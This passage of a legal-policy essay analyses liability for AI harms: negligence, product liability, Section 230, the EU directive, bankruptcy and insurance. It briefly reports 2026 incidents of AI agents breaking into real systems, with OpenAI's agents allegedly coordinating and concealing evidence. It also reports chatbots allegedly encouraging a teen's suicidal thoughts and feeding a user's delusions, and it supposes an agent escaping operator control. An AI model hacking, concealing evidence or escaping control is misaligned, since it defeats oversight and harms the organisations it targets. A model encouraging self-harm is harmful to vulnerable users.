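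California then sued OpenAI over the same attack (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, November 16, 2026). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI". Other developers' models have also broken into real systems, but that wouldn't excuse OpenAI if it broke the law. Anthropic's incidents also differed from OpenAI's in relevant ways, since Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence.

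### Proposals to make suing easier

Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new regulation. Legal experts told her that those laws may not be strong enough, and that few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be.

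At a Senate hearing on September 30, Republican Senator Josh Hawley argued that companies should answer for agents they design recklessly. He and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, are sponsoring the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The bill had been introduced by October 1, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

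This would remove much of the difference between negligence and hacking law. Almost every frontier model can now hack, so a developer's liability would depend mainly on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Hand's formula is a test of the same thing, and the probabilities would be just as uncertain. Such uncertainty is easier to accept when the penalty is damages rather than prison, and there is a good case for limiting the criminal part of the bill to developers that knew of a danger and ignored it.

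Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes the main political objection. Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee stressed the need to compete with China, and Senator Joni Ernst said that the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind. This objection is stronger against mandatory approval than against liability, because under liability a careful developer can release its model without waiting for approval. Still, a company that can't tell in advance how much care a court will demand may delay useful models or avoid risky research.

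Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that state tort law is flexible enough to cover new situations, but that hacking laws may fail because they require proof of intent. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports two of Ohm's proposals. One would let consumers sue developers and deployers under the federal hacking law when an agent commits a cyberattack. The other would impose strict liability for deaths and serious injuries tied to such attacks. Strict liability would remove the need to estimate the probability in Hand's formula, but victims would still have to prove causation.

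Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of her CLAIM Act on October 7. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Third parties such as Hugging Face have the most to gain because they have no contract with the developer to rely on. Bessent and Sacks prefer existing law, which counts against the draft, but a bill that helps victims use the courts is closer to their position than mandatory testing would be. A more practical worry is that easier lawsuits could discourage developers from publishing candid accounts of their mistakes like Anthropic's.

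Senate negotiators have also discussed writing a duty of care into federal law. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. In the version of the proposal described in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps. The government could then check whether a developer was being careful before anyone was harmed, but victims would benefit only if they could rely on the same duty in court.

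The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume causation in some negligence cases and order companies to disclose evidence. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says several members of the European Parliament see the 2026 incidents as evidence that people and businesses lack full protection when a developer's experiments harm them. Henna Virkkunen says the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents, but fines under the Act don't compensate the organisations that an agent breaks into.

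## When an AI system counts as a defective product

If a developer took every reasonable precaution and still sold a dangerous product, a negligence claim would fail, because negligence concerns the company's conduct. Under strict product liability, the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that anyone was careless.

If a developer tests a medical model thoroughly but misses a flaw that later injures a patient, the patient has a weak negligence claim but possibly a good product liability claim. Product liability can also reach sellers and component makers, which matters when several companies contribute to one system. It protects some people who never bought the product. Florida's Supreme Court, for example, extended it to foreseeable bystanders in 1976.

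Product liability offers little help to the organisations that AI agents broke into during tests in 2026. A claim normally requires that the defendant supplied the product to someone, and those intrusions resulted from developers using their own models.

### Three kinds of defect

American law recognises manufacturing, design and warning defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a hairline crack. The maker is liable for harm the defect causes, however good its quality control was. Such defects are probably rare in chatbots. Every customer of a hosted model uses the same weights, so a harmful answer usually comes from the design. The clearest exception would be a server that ran a corrupted version or left out a filter. A claimant could also argue that an answer that breaks the developer's published rules departs from the intended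 design. The developer would reply that those rules describe a goal that every model sometimes falls short of.

A design defect affects every copy of a product. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The risk-utility test compares the danger of a design with the burden of avoiding it, including any added expense or loss of usefulness. In 1998 the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and academics, recommended requiring claimants to show a reasonable alternative design, but not every state does so. Florida has kept the consumer-expectations test. California uses both tests. Under its risk-utility test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

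A product has a warning defect if the maker failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. The claimant has to show that a proper warning would have made a difference, which is hard if users click past warnings. Warnings helped OpenAI win a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that because of ChatGPT's disclaimers, no reasonable person could have taken its output as stating actual facts. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would help less against a claim about emotional dependence, because it warns of a different danger.

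For designs and warnings, strict liability is less strict than its name suggests, because the risk-utility test is close to Hand's formula and has the same difficulties. The main advantage for claimants is that they can build the case around the product, without having to prove who at the company knew what.

### Is a chatbot a product?

The best-known ruling on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the companion app Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, so at that stage she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true.

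Sewell was 14 when he downloaded the app in April 2023. It let users talk to chatbots that played characters, and it was rated suitable for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. Another chatbot presented itself as a licensed therapist. He became withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. A real therapist diagnosed him with anxiety without knowing about the app. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with a chatbot, and took his own life.

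The company argued that Character.AI was a service, and that product law doesn't apply to words and ideas. American courts have generally agreed with the second point. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver, because his claim concerned the app's design and not its content. Conway drew the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product only to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems, and not from ideas or expressions within it.

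A language model's design is hard to separate from its expression. An age check is clearly part of the design, but the characters' habit of stuttering and saying "Uhm" is both a design choice and a form of expression. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. If other courts accept this reasoning, almost any harmful output could support a design claim, since a claimant can usually name a filter that would have stopped it.

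The company also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of university slides, quotes the company's comparison of the case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought the defendants had not explained how a chatbot resembles a video game or a social media site in the ways that matter. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubts about whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to a language model.

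The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, calls this analysis "cursory" and says the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The objection seems strong for claims about what the characters said, but weaker for the missing age check, which conveys no message.

Conway dismissed only one claim at this stage, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google stayed in the case partly because of its alleged role in integrating its models into the app. In July 2025 she refused to allow an early appeal. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no higher court reviewed her ruling.

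### The cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling his parents about them. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025).

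The family's amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The Raines could therefore still win if the court decided that ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The label could matter a lot, because courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

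According to Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, OpenAI also blames "misuse" of ChatGPT and argues that its liability is limited. Neither argument looks decisive. Misuse is usually a defence only if the maker couldn't have foreseen it, and it seems easy to foresee that an unhappy teenager will confide in a chatbot. American courts rarely let a company use its terms to escape strict liability for a consumer's physical injury.

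The Raines' case is still pending. In February 2026 a judge grouped it with eleven others in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), so that one court can handle their shared questions. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints filed on October 13 and 14. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, an accusation that doesn't depend on ChatGPT being a product. Florida brought a similar case in June, so courts in nine states may give different answers. Google also faces a product claim over the use of Gemini on school laptops, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

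Two lawsuits show why protecting bystanders matters. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that a separate state lawsuit over the same deaths was not reason enough to dismiss his estate's case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Soelberg's mother was not the one using ChatGPT, so a claim on her behalf has to rest on a duty or a product rule that covers people other than the user.

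Social media litigation is the nearest guide to how a jury might react. In March 2026, Meta and YouTube lost a trial in Los Angeles over claims that they had designed their platforms to hook young users, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications*. Earlier in the California social media litigation, a judge had ruled that the platforms were not products but had allowed negligence claims to continue. If the OpenAI cases go the same way, whether a chatbot is a product may matter less than the parties expect.

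### What would a safer chatbot look like?

A claimant who can point to a safer design has a much stronger case, even in states that don't require one. The claimant needs to identify a change that the developer could have made, not just say that the model should have given a better answer. The claimant also needs evidence that the change would probably have prevented the injury, and some account of what it would have cost and what other users would have lost.

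A developer can add many safeguards without knowing why its model produced a particular answer, because they work outside the model. Examples include an age check, a limit on session length and an alert to a parent. Claimants can point to these safeguards if developers argue that nobody can redesign an answer. The developers' argument would be that a claimant can't say which line of code was wrong if nobody can trace the answer to one. The National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a model makes the choices it does.

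The Raines allege that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If that is true, it's good evidence that blocking was technically possible. It's weaker evidence about the harm that blocking could do, because cutting off a person in distress does much more harm than wrongly refusing someone a song lyric.

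For example, suppose that in 1,000 of every million conversations the user is in real danger, and that a detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It flags 900 conversations correctly and 9,990 wrongly. If the chatbot ended every flagged conversation, it would cut off about eleven people by mistake for each one in danger. Showing a helpline number in all 10,890 conversations would do very little harm. A claimant would therefore do better to propose a mild response to one flag and a stronger one, such as involving a person, when flags recur over weeks. The stronger response is justified because repeated flags for one user are much less likely to be false alarms.

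Later improvements can also serve as evidence. In negligence cases, a claimant usually can't use a company's later repairs to prove that the company was careless. California's Supreme Court held in 1974 that this restriction doesn't apply to strict liability. If OpenAI added a safeguard after Adam Raine's death, his parents could use that change to show the safeguard was feasible.

### Section 230 and text that a model writes

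Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. A person defamed in a Facebook post can therefore usually sue the author but not Meta. Section 230 doesn't protect a service from claims over content it helped to create, and a developer whose model writes an answer seems to have helped create that answer. Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* quotes Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the law, as saying that when ChatGPT creates illegal content, "Section 230 will not be a defense."

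A developer could argue that its model only rearranges other people's writing from the training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that people also rearrange words they have seen before, and are still liable for what they write. It adds that the argument should fail if the false statement did not exist until the chatbot produced it. The developer would have a stronger defense if its chatbot had searched the web and repeated a page word for word.

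Lower courts have reached different results, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. A federal court in California held that X kept its Section 230 protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. In two cases against Meta, the same court found that the protection might not cover AI tools that improve or rewrite advertisements. These rulings are fairly easy to reconcile, because removing a post creates no new text. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter caution that one of the Meta rulings, *Bouck*, came before the court had established any facts and doesn't bind other courts. But Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as more broadly reluctant to apply the protection to generative AI early in a case. A developer would be unwise to rely on the protection for text that its own model wrote.

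Congress could settle whether AI is a product. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings, while allowing stronger state laws. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

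### The European Union's new rules

The EU has had rules on liability for defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new law, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, though a substantial change to an existing model may make it a new product. Member states have until the same date to put the directive into national law. Victims in a country that misses this deadline may have to wait to use the new rules, because a directive alone can't normally impose duties on a private company.

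Article 4 makes software a product, whether it runs on a user's device or in the cloud. A company that develops an AI agent or sells one under its own brand counts as the manufacturer and can't use a contract to exclude its liability to victims, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. The developer of a model inside another company's app can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, victims can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

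A manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise after the sale. It can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the product is still under its control and the defect came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive doesn't itself oblige anyone to issue updates, but a developer that leaves a known flaw in a hosted model takes a legal risk for as long as the model stays online.

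The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. If the victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use or broke mandatory safety rules, which can include parts of the AI Act. In a technically complex case, a victim who still faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link only has to show that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

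A company also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence in some circumstances. Frontier developers may try to use it because they don't fully understand their own models. But the defence depends on what the most advanced knowledge would have revealed, so a developer couldn't excuse itself by saying it hadn't run a published test. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the award, but a hacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce the company's liability to the victim.

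The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The exemption covers a volunteer who publishes a small model, but a company that builds that model into a paid product is responsible for the product. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away model weights to attract customers to its paid services. If the licence restricts how people may use the model, the software may not count as free and open-source.

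### A patient's injury and a customer's money

Suppose a German company launches a health app in January 2027, using an American developer's model. A woman with epilepsy asks how to come off her medicine, and the app gives her a schedule that is far too fast. She has a seizure, breaks her arm and loses €6,000 in wages.

American courts already have similar cases. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A pastor also sued OpenAI, alleging that dangerous advice from ChatGPT made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

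Under the directive, the German company is the manufacturer, and the American developer may also be liable if its model was defective. The court would consider how much safety the public is entitled to expect, given the app's foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. In an app that offers health advice, a dangerous dosing schedule looks like a defect. The same schedule is less clearly a defect in a general chatbot that tells users to see a doctor, even though its developer can expect medical questions.

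The company's best argument is that information harmed the woman, and that information is not a product. The directive's preamble says so, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in 2021. A newspaper's health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

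The woman would reply that the schedule didn't exist until the software generated it, so the fault lay in how the software worked. Her argument seems better, because otherwise the directive would fail to cover many of the injuries that AI software is most likely to cause. The Court of Justice may well have to decide. If she wins this point, she can ask for the app's logs and the company's tests of its dosing advice. She can also recover the wages she lost because of her injury.

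Suppose the company also sells an agent that pays bills, and a fault makes it send €40,000 of a customer's money to a stranger. The customer's claim under the directive fails, even though the defect should be easy to prove. Article 6 covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, and the preamble states that pure economic loss does not by itself create liability.

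The same agent could cause several kinds of loss, and the directive would treat them differently:

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| €40,000 sent to a stranger | No, it is pure economic loss |
| Burst pipes after the agent turns off the heating at home | Yes, as damage to property |
| The cost of restoring deleted family photographs | Yes, as destruction of private data |
| Deleted files that the customer used for work | No, because it excludes data used for professional purposes |
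| A medically recognised psychological illness caused by the fault | Yes, as personal injury, but it would not bring back the €40,000 |

The usual reason for excluding financial losses is that they spread much further than injuries. One faulty update could lose money for thousands of customers, and then for the businesses they would have paid. Customers and companies can also divide financial risks between them by contract. That argument is reasonable for two banks, but less so for someone who accepts an app's standard terms. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned on October 13 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the losses themselves.

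The customer can still try contract law, consumer law, payment rules, or negligence. The result in negligence would depend on the country, since French law generally compensates financial harm caused by carelessness and German law usually doesn't. Product claims have a similar limit in parts of the United States. In a case about online gambling, a federal court held that New York product liability law requires a physical injury, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

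### The liability directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have covered any kind of loss that national law already compensates, and both businesses and individuals could have used it. It would therefore have helped some claimants whom the product directive leaves out.

Its most important rule was a presumption about causation. A victim would first have had to prove that a company broke a duty meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI did, and that the AI's output caused the damage. The court would then have presumed that the breach led to the output, unless the company showed otherwise. For AI systems outside the AI Act's high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if the link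 between breach and output was excessively difficult to prove. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

These rules would have only partly helped the customer who lost €40,000. She would still have had to show that the company was at fault, and German law would still have excluded most losses of this kind. A business whose records an agent had deleted might have benefited more if it could prove a breach but not how the breach had affected the agent.

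The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the withdrawal was also part of the Commission's effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The intrusions by AI agents revived the argument, which on October 22, 2026, divided the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. She wants a new law that also covers the testing and development of AI.

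Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, and that parts of it are not yet in force. Her group argues that Europe needs less regulation. But Risto Uuk told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German member of the same group, is among those who see gaps in the law, and that Voss has criticised how the Commission enforces the AI Act.

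For products on sale, Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the new product directive will already treat AI software much like a charger. Her case is stronger for harm during testing, before a company has sold anything, and for harm to businesses, which can't claim under the directive. Kokalari has a point that Europe should see how its existing rules work before adding more. But waiting for the AI Act to take full effect won't close these gaps, because the Act's fines don't compensate victims.

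## Harms too large for the developer to pay

Winning a claim helps a victim only if the defendant can pay. Ability to pay is one of the four factors Shavell uses to compare liability and regulation. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how a lack of assets changes a company's decisions.

Suppose a developer worth $20 billion wants to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is

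1/1,000 × $200 billion = $200 million.

The developer can't lose more than it owns, so it expects to pay only

1/1,000 × $20 billion = $20 million.

Liability alone gives the developer no reason to spend more than $20 million on removing the risk, although society would gain from spending up to $200 million. A $50 million precaution that halves the risk would prevent $100 million of expected harm, but a developer that considered only its liability would skip it, because its expected liability would fall by only $10 million.

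Shavell points out that such a company may also take up an activity it should avoid altogether. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

The problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the precaution costs $15 million instead of $50 million. Under strict liability it still saves the developer only $10 million, so the developer skips it. Under negligence, it saves the developer the whole $20 million if a court would regard it as reasonable care. Negligence has this advantage only if the court knows which precaution to demand, which is difficult when test methods change every few months. The advantage also depends on how the economic model treats care. Shavell treats it as effort, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, finds that strict liability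 produces more care when care costs money.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

The company behind Character.AI, the companion app in the Garcia case, is a small, real-world example. On October 12, 2026, it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. When it filed, it had between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

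The lawsuits were only part of the cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports, from the chief executive's court declaration, that the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026 and was losing $8–9 million a month by August. Its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company partly blamed its legal costs, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

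Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, early in 2026, months before it filed. Google, a co-defendant in Garcia's case, could afford to pay regardless of what happened to Character.AI. The settlement terms are not public, so it is unclear how much the families received or who paid.

The remaining claims are unresolved. A Chapter 11 filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) notes that a child identified as A.D. filed a statement about the sale through a guardian. The company dropped a clause that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale.

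The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. A buyer would then get the app without the old lawsuits, and people with claims would have to seek payment from the money left in the bankrupt company. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that the winning bidder for the platform offered more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, and that Disney offered $20 million for a licence and some other assets. The cash part of the platform bid was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

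If Disney pays entirely in cash, the sales will raise about $45 million, which is less than the company's debts. Injured users normally rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, so they may recover only part of what they are owed unless an insurer or a co-defendant pays the rest. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early filings it reviewed about how the lawsuits would be treated.

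The case also shows that a company's value at release can be a poor guide to how much victims can later collect. Character.AI lost most of its value in three years. A frontier developer could lose most of its value much faster, because that value rests largely on expected future profits, which a catastrophe could destroy in a day. The $20 billion in the example is therefore probably too high.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

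American courts already impose strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the American Law Institute's modern test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

Applied to frontier AI, this rule would mainly affect the decision to release a model. If every reasonable precaution still left a 1 in 2,000 chance of the $200 billion loss, the expected harm would be $100 million. A careful developer would expect to pay nothing under negligence. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay only $10 million, because it can't pay more than its assets are worth.

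Victims might also struggle to persuade a court that strict liability applies. More than a billion people use AI, so a developer could argue that the activity is common. The victims would reply that very few companies train frontier models. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to the shipping of a toxic chemical, because it thought ordinary care could have prevented the spill. A developer could make the same argument, but it would then be claiming that careful work makes its models safe, which could help a victim who also sued for negligence.

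### Punitive damages after a warning

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a way to hold developers liable for the risk of harms that would exceed their assets. Courts normally award punitive damages, which are added to compensation, to punish malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also have courts award them when a developer causes a harm it can pay for and the case shows that it risked causing one too large to insure. The developer would in effect pay for the catastrophe in advance, while it still had the money.

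For example, suppose an AI agent escapes its operator's control and does $5 million of damage before anyone stops it, and that a similar failure in other circumstances could have caused the $200 billion loss. Ordinary damages leave $180 million of the expected harm unpaid, since the developer expects to pay only $20 million of the $200 million. If the chance of a warning accident is *w*, the punitive award *D* has to satisfy

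*w* × *D* = $180 million.

The award would be $9 billion if the chance of a warning were 1 in 50, and $36 billion if it were 1 in 200. The developer could pay only the smaller award. The method therefore works fully only if warnings are at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe. If a model could cause a disaster without causing any serious accidents first, Weil's proposal would add little.

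The developer might also learn to prevent the accidents that lead to these awards without making a catastrophe less likely, for instance by blocking only the kind of theft that led to the last award. Courts would therefore have to reserve the awards for accidents whose causes resemble those of a catastrophe.

Constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the $9 billion punitive award in the example is 1,800 times the $5 million in compensation. The Court has allowed juries to consider harm that the defendant's conduct could have caused, which supports Weil's proposal. But in 2007 it barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. An award as large as the one in the example would probably require the Court to change its approach.

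As with Hand's formula, critics doubt that courts can estimate such small probabilities. If the jury thought the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right award would fall from $9 billion to $900 million. Proponents reply that regulators and insurers have to make the same estimate, often with less evidence than a court has after an accident. They add that a developer responds to the average award it expects, so individual mistakes matter less if they cancel out. But the mistakes may not cancel out, because a jury that has just heard about a frightening accident may consistently overestimate the risk.

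### Compulsory insurance

A developer has little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If the 1 in 1,000 risk were annual, insuring the whole $200 billion at a fair price would cost $200 million a year. The developer would spend $180 million of that to cover losses it would never otherwise have to pay.

If the law required full cover, the developer would pay for the whole expected harm through its premium. How much care it took would then depend on whether the insurer could observe its precautions. An insurer that could verify the $50 million precaution would cut the premium by $100 million, so the developer would take the precaution. If the insurer could not verify it, the premium would stay the same, and a fully insured developer would have no financial reason to take any care. Shavell gives the example of a utility with $200 million in assets that has to buy $1 billion of cover.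 It might then skip inspections and staff training that it would have paid for if its own $200 million were at risk.

The amount of cover needed is another difficulty. The reinsurer Swiss Re estimates that natural disasters worldwide caused about $137 billion of insured losses in 2024, so no insurer is likely to offer one AI company $200 billion of cover. Smaller policies would help less than they appear to. A $10 billion policy might save the developer from bankruptcy after a moderate accident, but the developer could already have paid that amount. A $50 billion policy on top of the developer's own assets would raise the total available to $70 billion, so the developer and its insurer together would expect to pay $70 million.

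Requiring a modest amount of insurance makes more sense for smaller companies. A $50 million policy would have given Character.AI's remaining claimants a source of payment other than the sale of the business.

A legislature could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell objected that this excludes companies that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. A $200 billion minimum would leave frontier AI to a few of the world's largest companies. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that insurance requirements can also keep out companies with few assets.

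*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is more optimistic about a carefully designed insurance mandate, and favours one that concentrates on catastrophic losses, encourages a specialised insurer or a mutual owned by its policyholders, and stops developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. A specialised insurer would have more reason to employ people who can judge a developer's tests.

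### Pools, caps and state backing

The nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst reactor accidents. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended to the end of 2065.

Each large reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together come to roughly $16 billion. Operators are not liable for anything beyond that, but Congress promises to consider further compensation.

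This arrangement gives victims much more money than a single operator could, but it does little to make that operator careful. If a company with one reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $200 billion accident, the cost of its insurance and its own contribution for that accident would come to about

1/1,000 × ($500 million + $166 million) ≈ $0.7 million.

That is far below the $20 million that ordinary liability would cost the AI developer. Nuclear operators have other reasons to be careful, including the risk of losing an expensive plant and a federal regulator that can refuse or withdraw a licence. They also have a stake in each other's safety, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

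The United States has no licensing regulator for frontier models, so copying the nuclear scheme could weaken developers' incentives to be careful. A better design would make the developer at fault pay everything it could before the others contributed. If that developer paid $20 billion and four rivals paid up to $10 billion each, victims could collect up to $60 billion, and the rivals would have a good reason to report careless behaviour. The main drawback is that there are few frontier developers to share the cost, and one flaw in a widely copied method could affect several of them at once.

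Opponents regard a cap as a subsidy, because the public bears any harm above it. Estimates of the subsidy vary widely even for nuclear power. A 1990 study by the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year for each reactor, while the Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000. Defenders reply that bankruptcy already caps what a company pays, so the state will end up helping the victims of a catastrophe with or without a legal cap. They argue that it may as well set the terms in advance and charge the industry for its backing. That reply works for a cap above the developer's assets, but a $16 billion cap would leave our developer with $4 billion that victims could otherwise have claimed.

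### Parent companies and executives

Liability can also extend to people and companies with more money than the developer. If a parent company worth $1 trillion were responsible for its subsidiary's harm, the two together would expect to pay the full $200 million. Shavell thought extending liability this way reduces risk to the extent that the parent has assets at stake and can control what the subsidiary does.

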